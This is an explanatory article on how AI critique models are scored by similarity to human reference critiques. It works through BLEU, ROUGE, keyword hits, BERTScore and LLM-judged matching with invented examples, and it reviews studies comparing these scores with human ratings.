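# Scoring AI critiques by their similarity to human reference critiques

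## What a reference critique is and how it is used for scoring

An AI critic is a model that reads a piece of work, such as a research paper, a code change or an argument, and writes down what is wrong with it. To find out whether one version of a critic is better than another, developers often compare each version's critique with a reference critique, which is one a human has already written of the same work, and give a higher score for a closer match. The comparison may count shared words, look for terms from a fixed list, measure the distance between numerical representations of the two texts, or use a second language model to judge the match.

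Comparing an AI critique with a human one replaces judging its quality directly, which takes a lot of work. An arithmetic problem has one answer that a program can check, but a paper may have a dozen faults, and two reviewers who pick different ones can both be right. In *Beyond Imitation*, a study from the company Sakana AI and the National University of Singapore, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) compared human reviews of the same machine-learning papers. They used a version of BERTScore, a measure of closeness in meaning, that runs from −100 to 100. The reviews scored only about 12 to 18, depending on the conference. The reviewers may have disagreed or merely noticed different things, but either way there is no single correct review to mark against.

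The obvious alternative to using a reference critique is to check each point directly, which takes an expert. To confirm that a proof breaks at a certain lemma, someone has to work through the lemma. A review with ten criticisms needs ten such checks by someone who could more or less have written the review.

### The terms

Teo and colleagues describe a case that illustrates most of the terms used here. A graph-theory paper was withdrawn from a preprint server by its authors, with a one-line notice that Lemma 9 contained a flaw. An automatic reviewer of the same paper objected that the proof of Theorem 4 relied on Lemmas 7 and 9, and that the paper did not convincingly establish either lemma, especially the intricate algorithm in Lemma 9.

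The *item* is the work being critiqued, here the withdrawn paper. The *reference critique* is a human-written critique of the item, and evaluators score a model's critique against it. Here it is the withdrawal notice, but more often it is a referee's report or a colleague's comment on a code change. The *candidate critique* is the model-written critique that evaluators score, here the complaint about the two lemmas.

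A *decisive flaw* is a fault that by itself overturns the item's main claim or makes the item unusable. The flaw in Lemma 9 is decisive, since the authors withdrew the paper for that reason alone. Many real errors are not decisive. Teo and colleagues first had a language model plant contradictions at random places in papers. Some affected a claim in the abstract and others affected minor implementation details, so it made little sense to count them equally. The researchers then had a model map each paper's claims and evidence, and graded every planted error by its number of steps from a main claim.

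A *common objection* is a criticism that fits many items, such as weak baselines or unclear writing. In *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2022) give "This method should be private" as a remark that code reviewers often make. A common objection may well be true and useful to the person who receives it, but producing one takes little knowledge of the particular item.

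A *hard item* is an item whose decisive flaw few competent human reviewers find, such as an eighty-page proof with an error in a step that all but one of its referees take on trust. Hardness depends on the flaw and has little to do with the subject. For example, a paper on quantum gravity with an obvious sign error in its first equation is an easy item. An *incomplete reference* is a reference critique that omits valid flaws of the item, such as the report of a referee who took the proof's bad step on trust and complained about the notation.

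### Three questions behind one score

A critique can be good in at least three senses: it resembles the reference, its points are true, or it contains the point that matters most. A similarity score directly measures only the first. It is evidence of the other two only to the extent that the reference's own points are true and include the most important one.

In an example from Li and colleagues, BLEU, a score that counts shared words and word sequences, ranked a comment that wasn't a criticism above one that made much the same objection as the human reviewer. A programmer had lowered the level of a log message, so that it would no longer appear under the default settings. The reviewer objected that users would lose sight of how their server was configured, and wanted the old level back. CodeReviewer, the model that Li and colleagues had trained, said that the message helps with debugging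 and should stay visible. Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, said that the change was a good example of how to use Docker. Codex received a BLEU score of 8.83 and CodeReviewer 7.97, though the gap is small and BLEU is noisy on texts this short.

The truth of a critique has to be measured separately from its similarity to a reference. In an early study, *Can We Automate Scientific Reviewing?*, Yuan, Liu and Neubig (2021) asked annotators whether the evidence that reviews gave for their negative comments was valid. The annotators accepted about 76% of the evidence in human reviews and between 33% and 44% of the evidence in reviews from the six systems tested. The system that scored highest on ROUGE, another word-overlap measure, reached 35%, while the system with the most valid evidence came second from last on ROUGE. The order among the systems means little, because the hand-checked sample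 had only 28 papers and just one pair of systems differed significantly on validity, but the gap between systems and humans was significant for every system. Annotators also rejected about a quarter of the evidence in human reviews, so a candidate critique can match a reference closely and share its errors.

Teo and colleagues tested four reviewing systems on how well they caught planted errors and how closely their reviews resembled human ones. Their own system, which makes several passes over a paper before writing anything, caught more than 70% of the contradictions planted in main claims, about four times the rate of the best of its three rivals. Yet on most measures of similarity to human reviews, it scored relatively low. AgentReview, which simulates a whole panel of referees, produced the reviews most similar to human ones, but it was one of the three rivals that caught far fewer planted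 errors. The comparison covers only four systems, and the two tests used different papers and somewhat different set-ups, so it shows that the two rankings can differ but not how often they do.

One might hope to merge the questions by choosing a reference that states the decisive flaw and nothing else. Withdrawal notices come close to that, and the trouble then moves into the matching. Asked whether the complaint about Lemmas 7 and 9 exactly matched the notice about Lemma 9, a language model acting as judge answered no. Teo and colleagues therefore added a looser rule, which gives credit for raising a similar problem, and applied both rules to a set of withdrawn papers:

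| System | Exact match (%) | Similar problem (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Teo and colleagues' system | 16.11 | 26.07 |
| AI Reviewer | 9.00 | 13.74 |
| AgentReview | 5.69 | 18.48 |
| LLM-Review | 2.37 | 5.21 |

AgentReview and AI Reviewer swap places between the columns when only the judge's instructions change. The looser rule is fairer to the Lemma 9 complaint, but it also makes it easier for a vague complaint about roughly the right issue to pass as a discovery.

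### From translation to criticism

Kishore Papineni and colleagues published BLEU in 2002 as an automatic way to evaluate machine translation. Chin-Yew Lin and Eduard Hovy did similar work on summaries in 2003, which led to ROUGE. Scoring by similarity to a human reference suits both tasks fairly well, because the source text determines most of what a good translation or summary must contain, so two competent writers will produce much of the same content. A paper does not list its own faults, so two competent critics have much less reason to make the same points.

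Yuan and colleagues explicitly treated review writing as a kind of summarisation in which the summary also assesses aspects of the paper, such as originality and clarity. They trained summarisation models on a collection of 8,877 papers with 28,119 reviews. They claimed only that, although human reviewers are not perfect, knowing how close a generated review comes to theirs "may be informative". They listed the similarity measures ROUGE and BERTScore under "Others", after separate entries for decisiveness, comprehensiveness, justification and accuracy. Papers in the collection had about three reviews each, and Yuan and colleagues scored a generated review by its best match among them instead of the average, because it need not be close to all of them.

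*REVIEWER2* (Gao, Brantley and Joachims, 2024) kept the best-match rule and applied BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore to a larger collection of 27,000 papers and 99,000 reviews. The three scores were now presented as measures of quality, alongside pairwise verdicts from GPT-4. The paper also gives a reason to be cautious about such scores. Reviews of the same paper tend to share general remarks but differ in their specific suggestions, so a model trained on them without further guidance drifts towards a "mean review" that is fairly close to every reference but says little about the paper. Yuan and colleagues had already seen a similar effect, with the sentence "The paper is well-written and easy to follow" appearing in more than 90% of their generated reviews.

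Code review researchers adopted the practice at about the same time. Li and colleagues used BLEU to score generated comments on roughly 10,000 test items, each against a single human comment. Where several people had commented on the same fragment of code, the dataset kept only the earliest comment, so a model that raised the second person's point would likely get no credit for it. Their best model scored 5.32 out of 100, which on its own would suggest that it had learned almost nothing. Because they considered review comments "diverse and non-unique", they also had six programmers rate the output on a hand-picked sample of 100 items. The same model received 3.60 out of 5 for informativeness and 3.20 for relevance.

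Later methods use language models for part of the matching. The survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces one such method to 2023. GPT-4 extracts the key comments from each review, then pairs those that mean the same thing, and the score is the share of comments that are paired. Four kinds of score are now in use. A *word-overlap score*, such as BLEU or ROUGE, counts shared words or word sequences. A *keyword hit* gives credit when the candidate contains a term from a fixed list. *Embedding similarity*, which includes BERTScore, measures how close two texts are after a model has turned each into a vector or a set of vectors. *LLM-judged similarity* is a language model's judgment of whether, or to what extent, two critiques say the same thing.

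Recent papers still report the older similarity scores. *EGTR-Review* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its compact review model beats its strongest structured rival by 0.85 points on one form of ROUGE. It acknowledges that no single text-similarity measure can fully capture the quality of an open-ended text like a review, and it also uses language-model judges and human experts. *Judgment-Grounded Expansion for Peer Review Generation* (2026) also reports ROUGE and BERTScore. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) treats BLEU and ROUGE as secondary diagnostics because a review can use the reference's vocabulary and argue the opposite. But much of its evaluation relies on a learned similarity model that still takes the human review as its reference, under the stated hypothesis that human reviews are the "gold standard" of scholarly critique. Teo and colleagues argue that the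 field has relied too heavily on imitation, but they too publish a full set of similarity scores for their own system.

### The case for similarity scores

The effort of human evaluation explains much of this persistence. Teo and colleagues call manual inspection at the necessary scale "cumbersome and unrealistic", and the older studies support this claim. Yuan and colleagues checked 28 of their 875 test papers by hand, and Li and colleagues showed their programmers one test item in a hundred. A developer who wants to compare twenty versions of a critic in a week cannot convene a panel for each, but can compute a similarity score for each in minutes, using references that reviewers already wrote for another purpose.

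Reference-based measures such as ROUGE and BERTScore are also repeatable, which Wu and colleagues list as an advantage. The same two texts always receive the same score, and anyone can reproduce a published comparison. Human raters disagree with one another, and the judgments of language models change with the order of the options and the wording of the prompt. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* gives the bias and variance of language-model judges as a reason for preferring a fixed similarity model.

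Similarity scores do carry some information. *Do Methods Support the Claims?* (2026) used BERTScore to compare human reviews with model-written reviews of the same paper and of other papers. The model-written review of the same paper scored higher for every paper in the test. This is an easy test, because a review could score higher by naming the right method and dataset even if it got everything else wrong. Still, a score that failed the test would be useless, and a developer can reasonably use one that passes to detect when an AI critic's reviews are not about the paper it was given.

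The main attraction of scoring against a reference critique is that the evaluator does not have to decide whether each criticism is right. Someone who knows no graph theory can score a critique of a graph-theory paper, because the referee who wrote the reference has already done the expert work. This works only to the extent that better reviews overlap more with human reviews of the same paper, which Wu and colleagues identify as the assumption underlying the whole approach. If the referee missed a bad lemma, a candidate critique that finds it gets no credit for doing so, and an evaluator who knows no graph theory cannot tell that it deserved any.

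## How the scores are computed, with a worked example

Suppose a paper claims that a model can diagnose a disease from medical scans with high accuracy, and a referee writes this reference critique:

> The same patients appear in both training and test sets. The baselines are weak and the writing is unclear.

Two AI critics review the same paper. Candidate A reads:

> The baselines are weak and the writing is unclear. More datasets are needed.

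Candidate B reads:

> Scans from one person leak across the split, so the reported accuracy is meaningless.

The referee identifies the decisive flaw in the first sentence. A model that saw a patient's scans in training may recognise that patient in the test, so its test accuracy is poor evidence of how well it would do on new people. The referee's other two points are common objections. A repeats both and adds a third, while B makes only the decisive point, in different words from the referee's. An author with time to read only one should read B, yet A does better on every score that a reader can work out by hand for this invented example.

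The counts below ignore punctuation and capitalization and treat each critique as one string of words. The reference has 19 words, A has 13 and B has 14.

### Shared words: BLEU and ROUGE

BLEU starts from precision, the share of the candidate's words that also occur in the reference. Plain precision is easy to inflate. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a "translation" that consists of the word "the" seven times. All seven words occur in the reference "The cat is on the mat", so its precision is 7/7. BLEU prevents this by clipping, which credits a word at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs twice in the reference, so the score falls to 2/7. In candidate A, clipping removes one match, because "are" occurs twice in A and only once in the referee's text, which leaves 9 matches out of 13 words.

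BLEU then repeats the count for runs of two, three and four consecutive words, known as n-grams:

| Length of run | A: matched / total | B: matched / total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 9/13 | 3/14 |
| 2 words | 8/12 | 0/13 |
| 3 words | 7/11 | 0/12 |
| 4 words | 6/10 | 0/11 |

The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a brevity penalty (BP):

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

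$c$ is the length of the candidate and $r$ is the length of the reference. The penalty is needed because a candidate containing only "of the" could get perfect precision. For A, the geometric mean is 0.65 and the penalty is 0.63, so BLEU is 0.41.

B gets zero because it shares no two consecutive words with the reference, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. Papineni and colleagues expected this to be extremely rare, since they add up the counts over a whole test corpus before dividing. It is very common when scoring one short comment, so software replaces the zeros with small values. *AesCanvas* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) scores critiques of photographs and paintings with SacreBLEU, a standard program. By default, SacreBLEU counts the first row with no matches as half a match, the next as a quarter and the next as an eighth. That would give B a score of 0.03.

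The brevity penalty makes sense in translation, where a short output has probably left something out, but it also lowers the score of a critique that reports only the flaw that matters. Suppose a third candidate copies the referee's first sentence word for word and stops there. All four of its precisions are 1, but it has 10 words against the reference's 19, so its BLEU score is $e^{-0.9}$, or 0.407, just below A's 0.408.

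Papineni and colleagues warned that BLEU often departs from human judgment on individual sentences. A system that writes "East Asian economy" loses credit if all the references say "economy of East Asia". They expected such accidents to cancel out over a corpus, because every system is scored against the same references, which were written by several translators with different styles. There is less reason to expect this when scoring critics. A critic that habitually makes common objections in the stock phrases referees use has an advantage on every item over one that describes specific faults in its own words, and averaging over more items doesn't remove that advantage.

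Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, defined the basic version of ROUGE as recall, the share of the reference's words that the candidate contains. Many papers now use the same name for F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With $m$ clipped matches of single words, ROUGE-1 is:

$$P = \frac{m}{c}, \qquad R = \frac{m}{r}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2m}{c+r}$$

A has 9 matches, so its F1 is 18/32, or 0.56. B has 3 matches, so its F1 is 6/33, or 0.18. B's matches are "the" twice and "is" once, which carry none of its meaning.

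On recall alone, the scores are 0.47 and 0.16. The choice between recall and F1 matters because making a candidate longer never lowers its recall, but does lower its F1 if the extra words match nothing. Papers don't always make clear which one they use. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* describes ROUGE-1 as an F1 but gives a formula for recall.

ROUGE-L replaces $m$ with the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. This is the nine-word sentence about baselines and writing for A and "the … the … is" for B, so the scores are the same as for ROUGE-1, 0.56 and 0.18. ROUGE-L partly accounts for word order. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The candidate "police kill the gunman" scores 0.75, while "the gunman kill police", which swaps killer and victim, still scores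 0.50.

### Keyword hits

To count keyword hits, Hu and colleagues use ten categories, including composition, colour and lighting, each with its own fixed trigger words. A critique's score is the number of categories it touches:

$$\text{hits}(x) = \sum_{d \in D} m(x, d)$$

where $m(x,d)$ is 1 if critique $x$ contains a trigger for category $d$ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the list of terms for paper reviews is "baselines", "writing", "datasets", "novelty" and "leakage". A gets 3 hits. B gets none, because it contains "leak" and not "leakage". The referee's critique gets 2, so A outscores the human critique it partly repeats. This kind of count doesn't use the reference. If an evaluator instead drew the terms from the reference, such as "patients", "training", "test", "baselines" and "writing", A would get 2 hits and B would still get none.

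Hu and colleagues use their count to describe how broad a critique is. They note that a higher count doesn't necessarily mean the points are relevant, accurate or grounded in the image. The count also favours common objections. Whoever writes the list of terms must do so before seeing the items, so the list will contain terms that fit many items and is unlikely to include the words for a flaw peculiar to one paper.

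### Distance between vectors

Embedding similarity is meant to recognise that "the same patients" and "scans from one person" are about the same thing. A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, a list of numbers that depends partly on the surrounding words. To compare whole texts, the evaluator averages the token vectors of each text into one vector and takes the cosine of the angle between the two averages:

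$$\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\| \, \|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

The actual scores for A and B depend on the model, but an idealised case shows the effect of averaging. Suppose a model gives every paraphrase of an objection the same direction, at right angles to the directions of all other objections. If the four directions stand for leakage, baselines, writing and datasets, the reference is (1, 1, 1, 0), A is (0, 1, 1, 1) and B is (1, 0, 0, 0). The cosine with the reference is 2/3, or 0.67, for A and $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58, for B. A scores higher even though the model handles every paraphrase correctly, because the reference's vector blends three objections equally, and A shares two of them while B shares only one.

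The model that Hu and colleagues use processes at most 512 tokens, which is more than enough for a comment on a photograph. A full peer review can be longer, and any text after the first 512 tokens has no effect on the score.

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, skip the averaging and keep one vector per token. They motivate the method with the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU gives a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad" than to "consumers prefer imported cars", because the wrong sentence shares more words. BERTScore pairs each token in the reference with the most similar token in the candidate, and averages those similarities to get recall. It then does the same in the other direction to get precision. With vectors scaled to length 1, reference tokens $\mathbf{x}_i$ and candidate tokens $\mathbf{y}_j$:

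$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i} \max_{j}\, \mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\mathbf{y}_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j} \max_{i}\, \mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\mathbf{y}_j, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Take just the phrase "the same patients" from the reference and "one person" from B, with these made-up similarities:

| | one | person |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| same | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| patients | 0.3 | 0.8 |

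The best matches for the three reference words are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so recall is 0.60. The best matches for the two candidate words are 0.6 and 0.8, so precision is 0.70 and F1 is 0.65. The matching is "greedy", meaning that each token takes its best match even if another token has the same one, so "one" is matched with both "the" and "same". ROUGE-1 would give these two phrases zero, so on the full texts B should trail A by less than it does under ROUGE. But A contains nine of the referee's words in their original order, and those will match almost perfectly.

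Raw BERTScores tend to crowd into a narrow range. In *AesCanvas*, which reports them unadjusted, all twelve models fall between 0.635 and 0.724. Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaling to make the numbers easier to read. They compute the average score $b$ of a million pairs of randomly chosen sentences and treat it as the new zero:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{R - b}{1 - b}$$

If $b$ were 0.85, raw scores of 0.90 and 0.88 would become 0.33 and 0.20. Rescaling makes the gap look bigger but keeps the order the same, so it can't correct a wrong ranking. Because rescaling changes the values, a raw BERTScore in one paper is not comparable with a rescaled one in another.

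BERTScore also has an optional setting, which Hu and colleagues leave off, that gives rare words more weight. It weights each token by its inverse document frequency (idf), which is $-\log$ of the share of reference texts that contain it. If "baselines" occurs in 400 of 1,000 reviews and "patients" in 10, their weights are 0.92 and 4.6. This would favour B's kind of criticism somewhat, since common objections consist largely of common words. But rarity is a poor measure of importance, since the name of an obscure dataset would get a high weight even in a trivial remark.

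### Asking a language model

In the simplest form of LLM-judged similarity, the LLM gives a single rating, such as a number from 1 to 5 or a yes or no. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* uses a variant called a reranker, which takes the two texts together as input. Its score is the probability that the next word is "yes" rather than "no".

A single rating doesn't show which points matched, and different similarity models can give different rankings. In *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, the reranker rates GPT-5.2's reviews closest to the human ones, at 0.95, compared with 0.90 for InternReviewer's. POLAR, a second learned similarity model, ranks InternReviewer first, but InternReviewer had been trained to raise its POLAR score. Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* that language-model judges may also reward verbosity, or polished writing that is factually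 wrong.

Counting matched points is more transparent. The prompt in *Review Arcade* (2026) asks the judge for recall, the share of the human review's "atomic" points (distinct claims or observations) that the model's review also makes. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) also computes precision and combines the two. With $M$ matches, $a$ points in the candidate and $h$ points in the reference:

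$$P = \frac{M}{a}, \qquad R = \frac{M}{h}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2M}{a + h}$$

This is the ROUGE-1 formula with points in place of words.

A would still score higher than B if the judge never misread a paraphrase. The reference has three points. A has three, of which two match, so its F1 is 4/6, or 0.67. B has one point, which matches, so its F1 is 2/4, or 0.50.

Even with a perfect judge, these scores depend on choices such as how a critique is divided into points and how strict a match has to be. If the judge splits B into two claims, that scans leak and that the accuracy is meaningless, and matches only the first, B's F1 drops to 2/5, or 0.40. If a candidate consists of the single sentence "The comparisons and the presentation need work", a lenient judge might match it to both the baselines and the writing. Its recall is then 2/3 and its precision is 1/1, which gives an F1 of 0.80, higher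 than A or B. (The short formula $2M/(a+h)$ doesn't apply here because it assumes one-to-one matches.) *Review Arcade* guards against such matches with a rule that a vague, generic criticism does not capture a specific technical flaw.

Some methods restrict which points the judge may compare. *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* (2025) compares a generated limitation only with human-written ones about the same aspect of the paper. This avoids some spurious matches, but misclassifying a point can prevent a true match. B mentions both the data split and the reported accuracy, so a classifier might put it under results and the referee's point under experimental design.

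Scoring by recall alone rewards long lists. If A added ten common objections and none of them matched, its recall would stay at 0.67 but its F1 would fall to 4/16, or 0.25. *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of AI reviewing, reports recall. Human reviewers in its 2025 sample made 5.58 atomic criticisms on average, and the models often made more. The best model recalled 93% of the human criticisms and the worst 70%, but recall doesn't measure how many other points an author would have to read.

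*GoodPoint* (Mun, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses stricter rules and reports much lower recall. It first discards pairs of points whose embedding similarity is below 0.45, then uses GPT-5.2 to judge whether each remaining pair matches. On a hand-labelled sample, GPT-5.2's verdicts on pairs of human and model points had an F1 of 0.906. *GoodPoint* draws five points at random from each model's output so that longer reviews gain no advantage, and its reference contains only points that several reviewers raised and the reviewed paper's authors accepted and acted on. The best recall among the six models was 0.169. The rules probably account for most of the gap between that and *PRAIB*'s 0.93, so a recall figure means little without knowing how the evaluators chose and counted the points.

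### Negation and truth

Inserting "not" twice into candidate A tests how each score handles negation. The candidate now begins "The baselines are not weak and the writing is not unclear", which contradicts the referee on both points.

| Score | A | B | A with "not" inserted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, smoothed | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Keyword hits, first list | 3 | 0 | 3 |
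| Matched points, perfect judge | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |

BLEU falls noticeably, but only because the new words break up matching phrases. Inserting "very" instead of "not" would produce the same BLEU and ROUGE scores, although it would make the criticism stronger. The version that contradicts the referee still scores higher than B, which agrees with the referee about the flaw that matters, on every measure in the table except matched points.

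Embeddings do not reliably solve this problem. Oliva and colleagues report that they can represent two sentences as similar even when a negating particle gives them opposite meanings. BERTScore still matches "weak" with "weak" and "unclear" with "unclear". The surrounding "not" shifts their vectors a little, and two added tokens have no close match. A capable language-model judge should detect the reversal, which is an advantage of using one.

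The scores in the table don't depend on whether a criticism is true, because none of the calculations uses the paper. Suppose the authors had kept each patient's scans on one side of the split, and the referee misread the methods section. Then B would be wrong and A's complaints might be the only valid ones, but every score would stay the same. In these formulas, "precision" means only agreement with the referee. *The Critique of Critique* (2024) uses the word for something closer to truth. It splits a critique into small units of information and counts how many are correct.

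### Paraphrase failure and weighting failure

Two faults put A ahead of B. In a *paraphrase failure*, the score misses a match because the two critiques use different words. In a *weighting failure*, the score finds every match but gives the decisive flaw too little weight. The two faults need different remedies, and the example can isolate each one.

Replacing B with an exact copy of the referee's first sentence isolates the paraphrase failure. Only the wording changes, but B's ROUGE-1 score rises from 0.18 to 20/29, or 0.69, which is higher than A's 0.56. So the original B scored lower than A under ROUGE-1 because of its wording. Scoring the original B with the perfect judge isolates the weighting failure. B still scores lower than A, 0.50 to 0.67, and the only remaining cause is that the referee's three points count equally.

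ROUGE-1 ranks the copied sentence correctly, while the perfect judge would still put it second, because ROUGE-1 in effect weights each point by its length. The referee spent 10 of the 19 words on the leak, so that point is worth more than half of the recall. If the referee had written "Patient overlap between splits" instead, a candidate that copied those four words would score 8/17, or 0.47, while A would rise to 18/26, or 0.69. The ranking therefore depends on how many words the referee happened to use for each complaint.

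Several references for the same item help with paraphrase failure, because one of them may use the candidate's words. For ROUGE, Lin applies the best-match rule:

$$\text{score}(x) = \max_{i}\, \text{score}(x, r_i)$$

BLEU pools the references instead. It counts each word in the candidate at most as many times as the word appears in the reference that uses it most, so different words can match different references. Scores therefore rise with the number of references. In Papineni and colleagues' data, the same human translator scored 0.257 against two references and 0.347 against four.

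Now suppose a second referee writes: "The split is invalid because scans from one person fall on both sides." B's ROUGE-1 against this reference is 14/27, or 0.52, and A's is 4/26, or 0.15. Under the best-match rule, B rises from 0.18 to 0.52, while A keeps its 0.56 from the first referee. Averaging the two references gives 0.36 for A and 0.35 for B. The second reference nearly removes the paraphrase problem, but B still scores slightly below A under both rules.

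The best-match rule in effect scores a candidate against the referee's critique it most resembles. If a third referee had written only that the baselines are weak and the writing is unclear, A's score would rise to 18/22, or 0.82.

Weighting failure needs a weight. Let the leak count $w$ times as much as any other point. A's weighted recall is $2/(w+2)$ and B's is $w/(w+2)$, while their precision stays at 2/3 and 1. The F1 scores become:

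$$F_1(A) = \frac{4}{w+5}, \qquad F_1(B) = \frac{w}{w+1}$$

At $w = 1$ these equal the earlier scores of 0.67 and 0.50. B overtakes A when $w^2 + w - 4 > 0$, which means $w$ above about 1.56. If the leak counts double ($w = 2$), B leads by 0.67 to 0.57, and if it counts five times as much ($w = 5$), B leads by 0.83 to 0.40. Someone who thinks the leak makes the whole result worthless would choose a weight far larger than five.

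So a modest weight reverses the order here, partly because B has perfect precision. On recall alone, $w$ has to exceed 2, the number of other points that A matches. The required weight grows with the length of the reference. If a referee lists six criticisms and one critique matches the five minor ones, a critique that finds only the decisive flaw has higher recall only if that flaw counts more than five times as much as each minor one.

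Setting the weights brings back some of the expert judgment that the reference was supposed to replace. A language model can rate severity, but with mixed reliability. In *PRISM* (2026), 15 senior researchers re-scored flaws from 25 papers that a model had already rated. Chance-corrected agreement on severity (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was only 0.33, although the ratings never differed by more than one step. *PRISM* describes these differences as minor boundary cases, but they could matter for weighting. If the steps were used directly as weights, rating the leak 1 instead of 2 would be enough to give A the higher score again.

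Mun and colleagues get their weights from the referees instead. They treat a point as important if more than one referee raised it and the authors accepted and acted on it, and leave everything else out of the reference. The leak is the only point that the first two referees above both raised. Assuming the authors accepted it, B gets an F1 of 1 and A gets 0. But if the second referee had complained about the baselines and missed the leak, the leak would drop out of the reference, and A would get 0.50 and B would get 0.

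## Studies comparing the scores with human ratings

Invented examples can show how a similarity score goes wrong. To find out how often it does, researchers collect real critiques, have people rate them, and check whether the scores rank them in the same order as the ratings do.

### Two kinds of correlation

The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, written $\rho$. Researchers rank $n$ critiques by score and again by human rating, and take the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of each critique. If there are no ties:

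$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 if the two rankings are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Kendall's tau uses the same scale but compares critiques in pairs. If there are no ties, it is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

An automatic score can correlate with one kind of human judgment and not with another, so the meaning of a correlation depends on what people rated. Oliva and colleagues describe a 2005 study in which automatic scores measured whether a text had the right content better than whether it read fluently, and a 2009 study that mostly found the opposite.

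It also matters whether researchers compute the correlation per critique or per system. A per-critique correlation treats every critique as a separate data point. A system-level correlation averages the scores and the ratings of each critic, then compares the two rankings of critics. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) uses system-level correlation to estimate how well a score measures the overall quality of different systems, and per-item correlation to estimate how well it measures the quality of different outputs of one system. A developer choosing between two versions of a critic mostly needs a score with a high system-level correlation, while someone picking the best of ten critiques of the same paper needs one with a high per-critique correlation.

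A score's correlation with human ratings can differ a lot between whole systems and single texts. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports that, in translation into English, BLEU's correlation with human ratings is above 0.9 for whole systems but below 0.5 for single segments, where chance differences in wording do not average out. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) also found inconsistent results between the two levels for other kinds of generated text. A high system-level correlation is therefore little evidence that the score can be trusted on a single critique.

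### Ratings of agreement with the reference

The largest set of ratings for code review is GradedReviews, which Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built for *Deep Assessment of Code Review Generation Approaches*. They took every thirteenth item from the test portion of a widely used dataset, which gave them 1,291 human comments to use as references. Four tools had each generated a comment on the same code, making 5,164 candidates. Three of the paper's authors graded every candidate on a five-point scale:

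| Grade | Meaning | Comments | Median BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Identical to the reference | 39 | 100 |
| 4 | Equivalent, in different words | 49 | 8.62 |
| 3 | Correctly makes some of the reference's points | 63 | 6.95 |
| 2 | Loosely related to the reference | 323 | 5.12 |
| 1 | Unrelated to the reference | 4,690 | 1.94 |

BLEU scores rise with the grade, but scores for different grades overlap so much that the Spearman correlation is only 0.22. ROUGE reaches 0.25. The best of five embedding models reaches 0.38, but CodeBERT, another of the five, reaches only 0.12, lower than BLEU. The highest correlations come from language models given both comments and the same grading scale, with 0.47 for GPT-4o and 0.49 for DeepSeek-Coder.

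Some of BLEU's errors are extreme. One human reviewer wrote "swallow?", meaning that the code caught an error and silently ignored it. A tool produced the unrelated comment "stringbuilder?", which the raters gave a 1 but BLEU scored 70.71 out of 100. The question mark counts as a token, so half of the candidate's tokens match. One common kind of smoothing, which adds one to both the matches and the total for every run longer than one token, then gives exactly this score. The precisions for runs of one to four tokens are 1/2, 1/2, 1/1 and 1/1, and their geometric mean is 0.7071. The last two are 1/1 because a two-token comment has no runs of three or four tokens, so smoothing turns 0/0 into 1/1. "Unnecessary call to super" scored only 17.53, although it makes the same point as the reference "We don't need super here".

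The correlations need some care, because 90.82% of the comments share the lowest grade. The raters put those comments in no order, but a continuous score such as cosine similarity ranks nearly all of them, and Spearman's formula counts that as disagreement. Suppose a continuous score placed every comment with a higher grade above every comment with a lower one. With $t_g$ comments at grade $g$, its correlation would be:

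$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{\sum_g (t_g^3 - t_g)}{n^3 - n}} \approx 0.50$$

The embedding method's 0.38 is about three quarters of the best it could have achieved, and BLEU's 0.22 is a little under half. The language models give whole-number grades, which can tie wherever the raters' grades tie, so they could in principle reach 1. The gap between the embedding method's 0.38 and GPT-4o's 0.47 is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o recognises agreement better than embeddings do.

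The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic gives better evidence. It is 0 when two groups of comments have the same distribution of scores and 1 when the scores separate them completely. Between loosely related comments (grade 2) and equivalent ones (grade 4), it is 0.30 for BLEU, 0.35 for embeddings, 0.47 for GPT-4o and 0.55 for DeepSeek-Coder. Language models seem to be better at telling these two grades apart, although only 49 comments have a grade of 4.

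Jiang and colleagues also report that GPT-4o gave the same grade as the raters in 80.11% of cases. Giving every comment a 1 would have matched the raters more often, in 90.82% of cases.

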